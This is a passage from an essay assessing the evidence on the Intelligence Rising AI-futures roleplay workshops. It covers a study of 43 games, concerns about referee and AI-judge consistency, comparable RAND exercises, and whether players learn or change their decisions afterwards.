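When three people who knew each other well ran nearly everything, they could make up for some of this by talking to each other. That works less well for a larger team in several countries, whose newer members didn't help write the rules and need someone else to explain the reasons for earlier rulings.

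## What is known about the effect of the workshops?

The charity's workshops could teach players about AI, change the decisions they make at work, or provide evidence about how AI will develop. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a player can learn a lot about bargaining from an implausible story, and a game can be realistic without changing anyone's opinions.

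Most of the published evidence comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of 43 games. The study provides a fair amount of information about what happened during the games, little about what players took away from them, and none about what they did later.

### The study of 43 games

The study covers almost 200 hours of play, and its main data are the recollections of the three senior facilitators. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator, led the process. The facilitators agreed on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed their views.

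Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own post-game forms, and each wrote a separate list of answers. They then met on Miro, an online whiteboard, to sort the answers into groups and agree on a label for each group. Writing the lists separately made it harder for one person to set the agenda, but it could not correct faulty memories, and the facilitators had forms for only 17 of the games.

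Races between companies were the most persistent pattern. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take AI safety seriously while assigning most of their own researchers to build more powerful systems, and turned to safety only near the end. In most games governments backed their national companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

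Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. A team that had led for most of the game often discovered only in the last turns that a rival had stolen its technology.

Good outcomes nearly always required coordination, which players found difficult. They rarely agreed to slow down or to build the final technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement in secret.

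No team delayed releasing radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games and many players knew the risks well. Some groups agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built the technology. Those games often went better, but the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

The study mostly gives frequencies in words, such as "often" or "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether "quite a few" means six games or twenty. The facilitators' forms included a ranking of themes, so the study could have given at least a rough tally.

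### Are the games evidence about real AI futures?

In an earlier survey of methods, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), Avin concluded that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that several can widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce surprises.

A year later, Avin and colleagues made a somewhat stronger case for roleplay. They cited work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts very poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who acted out the conflict together did much better. Green and colleagues could compare each roleplay with what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet do that for a game that ends in the 2030s. The players of Intelligence Rising also have to deal with invented technology, not just invented negotiations.

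Some of the study's findings also follow from the game's rules. The game is designed so that companies outpace governments, which makes it unsurprising that governments fall behind. Cooperation improves the odds partly because fewer final systems mean fewer safety rolls. Close finishes were not always the result of the players' actions, since the facilitator sometimes introduced the breakthrough that let several companies finish together.

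The refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain in this way, because the rules allowed teams to wait. But the choice comes near the end of a four-hour session, when a team that waits probably gives up its chance of winning and won't see the future it has protected. A real company would still be operating after the decision, and its executives would have to live with an accident. The finding is still worth taking seriously, but it may reflect how people finish games as much as how they would handle dangerous technology.

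Other patterns depend on how players imagined their roles. The players representing the Chinese government and Tencent spent most turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to act as one. Players also tended to portray China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about safety. Most players were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. The facilitators acknowledge that players who feel confident in a role may not play it accurately. They found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

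The study leaves out all games that used the policy tree. This matters most for the finding that government teams were slow and unimaginative, since the tree might have helped with that. Comparing games with and without the tree would have been an obvious test, but the study has no comparison group of any kind.

Critics of wargaming also worry about the referee's power. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) draws on the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the person who resolves the moves is "the dominant player" rather than a neutral controller. To measure how far rulings can shift, Epstein took 378 actions from nine games with scripted players, kept the dice rolls fixed, and had AI judges set the difficulty of each action.

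Running the same judge a second time changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judge started from a number in the rulebook and could only adjust it, and 14% to 16% when the judge set the number on its own. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often the finding appeared.

Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than this. But in Intelligence Rising, a few different rulings on safety could decide whether a game counts as a success for cooperation or a warning about racing.

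Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede much of this. They note that the designers, facilitators and authors overlap, that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that the facilitators swapped lessons throughout, so their memories are not independent. They say they are bringing in more diverse designers and facilitators, and they hope to publish lessons from the newer ones. They also want other teams to build and run their own AI games so that the results can be compared.

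RAND, an American research organisation, has since run its own series of exercises. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 two-hour sessions, each on one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Repeating the same crisis with different people makes their decisions easier to compare. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe running a scenario about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents four times. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe running one about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus ten times, with 119 participants who included senior government officials.

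Groups playing Intelligence Rising largely create their own crises, so players seldom face the same choice in two games. This variety suits exploration. For example, if players can break a treaty in an afternoon, a real treaty like it probably needs better verification, and one game is enough to raise that question. But the games can't be used to estimate how likely an outcome is in the real world, so even if most of them end in a dangerous race, that doesn't mean a real one is likely.

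Press coverage has not always kept to this distinction. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but 43 games with these rules could not validate that alarm.

### Do players learn from the game?

The earliest evidence is about enjoyment. After more than 30 events, Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that satisfaction appeared high, that most players were interested in playing again, and that many wanted to read more about the subject, but they gave no figures. They also noticed some obstacles to learning. Players knew roughly what an American president does but often had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory does, and some were so overwhelmed by the growing list of research options that they chose at random.

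Players have published little about their experience. One player in a session with effective altruism groups in the Netherlands called it very entertaining and posted instructions so others could try it, but did not mention changing their views.

By 2025 the facilitators were making the much stronger claim that big changes in players' beliefs were possible, which had not been obvious to them at the start. They thought the game makes transformative AI seem possible by laying out a concrete path from the present to a very different world, and that this lets people discuss it in workplaces where it might otherwise sound too speculative. They also thought that many players became humbler about strategic plans, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and better at understanding rival actors' motives. They say these are all impressions from talking to players during and immediately after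 games.

Those impressions could easily be too favourable. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, many of whom presumably already thought that large changes were possible. Participants who have just enjoyed a game are also likely to tell the person who ran it that it was illuminating.

The facilitators' other evidence is ambiguous. Early in a game, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they worried about catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret this as the game broadening players' perspectives. But the technology in the game becomes more dangerous with every round, so the conversation would have shifted even if players' beliefs about the real world had stayed the same.

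Many players resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators wondered whether this was a realistic judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and mentioned the East India Company as a precedent. An evaluation of the workshops should therefore define in advance what counts as learning. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to treat agreement with the designers as learning and disagreement as a blind spot.

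The team has promised such an evaluation. CSER says that it assesses exercises through surveys before and after play, observation during the game and facilitators' reports, and that a series of papers based on these "will be published shortly". The 2025 paper also said that a separate study using surveys and interviews would follow "in due course". Neither the series nor the study appears to have come out by December 2026, so the main public evidence that players learn is still the opinion of the people who teach them. Academic papers are often late, so the delay doesn't mean that the results were disappointing.

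A basic test of the workshops' effect need not be difficult. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers gave an audience at Harvard the same anonymous survey before and after a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI might cause human extinction and about 35 minutes of discussion. They asked how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Afterwards, they also asked how familiar people had been with the arguments before the event, which helps to separate newcomers from those who had already made up their minds.

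The charity could ask the same questions at its own sessions in a few minutes and use the Harvard results as a benchmark. The facilitators believe that experiencing a scenario is often more effective than discussing it in the abstract. But a game takes about four hours and needs a trained facilitator, while the Harvard event took less than an hour, so the game ought to do noticeably better than a talk for at least some kinds of learning. Making players more worried would not be enough, because they can leave with stronger opinions but no better reasons for them.

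The closest published work on players of another AI game comes from HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Its researchers studied *Age of Intelligence*, a megagame (a roleplay for a large group), and 28 players answered a questionnaire about their experience and what they had learned. According to HvA, one player said in an interview that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals. This resembles what happened to the safety-minded players who ran companies in Intelligence Rising. The evidence on learning is again self-reported and concerns a different game, but it comes from the players.

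A game can teach well without being a good forecast. Epstein cites a panel of 16 experts on crisis exercises who agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and debriefing are important, but would not call realism essential. This partly defends Intelligence Rising against the objections to its rules. The defence is stronger for lessons about negotiation than for the lesson that AI may transform society within a decade or so, because that lesson is itself a forecast.

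### Do they make different decisions afterwards?

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of players months or years later. The facilitators' impressions extend only to shortly after the game, as do CSER's surveys, as far as CSER describes them. CSER mentions that successive cohorts of AI doctoral students have played. Course organisers evidently thought the exercise was worth repeating, but this is little evidence of what their students went on to do.

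The study follows only the three facilitators' views over several years. They became more worried about a military conflict over AI. They also became more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The game's effect on them is hard to isolate, because all three were studying AI professionally while ChatGPT appeared and the field changed.

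The study also gives a reason to expect modest effects. The facilitators concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how governments and companies develop AI, because these actors respond to incentives. An executive who attends a workshop still faces the same competitors and shareholders afterwards. The facilitators hope that exercises like theirs will help decision-makers adapt quickly and stay calm when something unfamiliar happens, which is a smaller and more plausible benefit than a change of strategy.

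The charity could test this. Half of a university class could play this term and the other half next term. Between the two sessions, both halves could work through the same unfamiliar AI crisis. If the students who had played asked better questions or noticed risks that the others missed, that would be much better evidence than any the charity has now.
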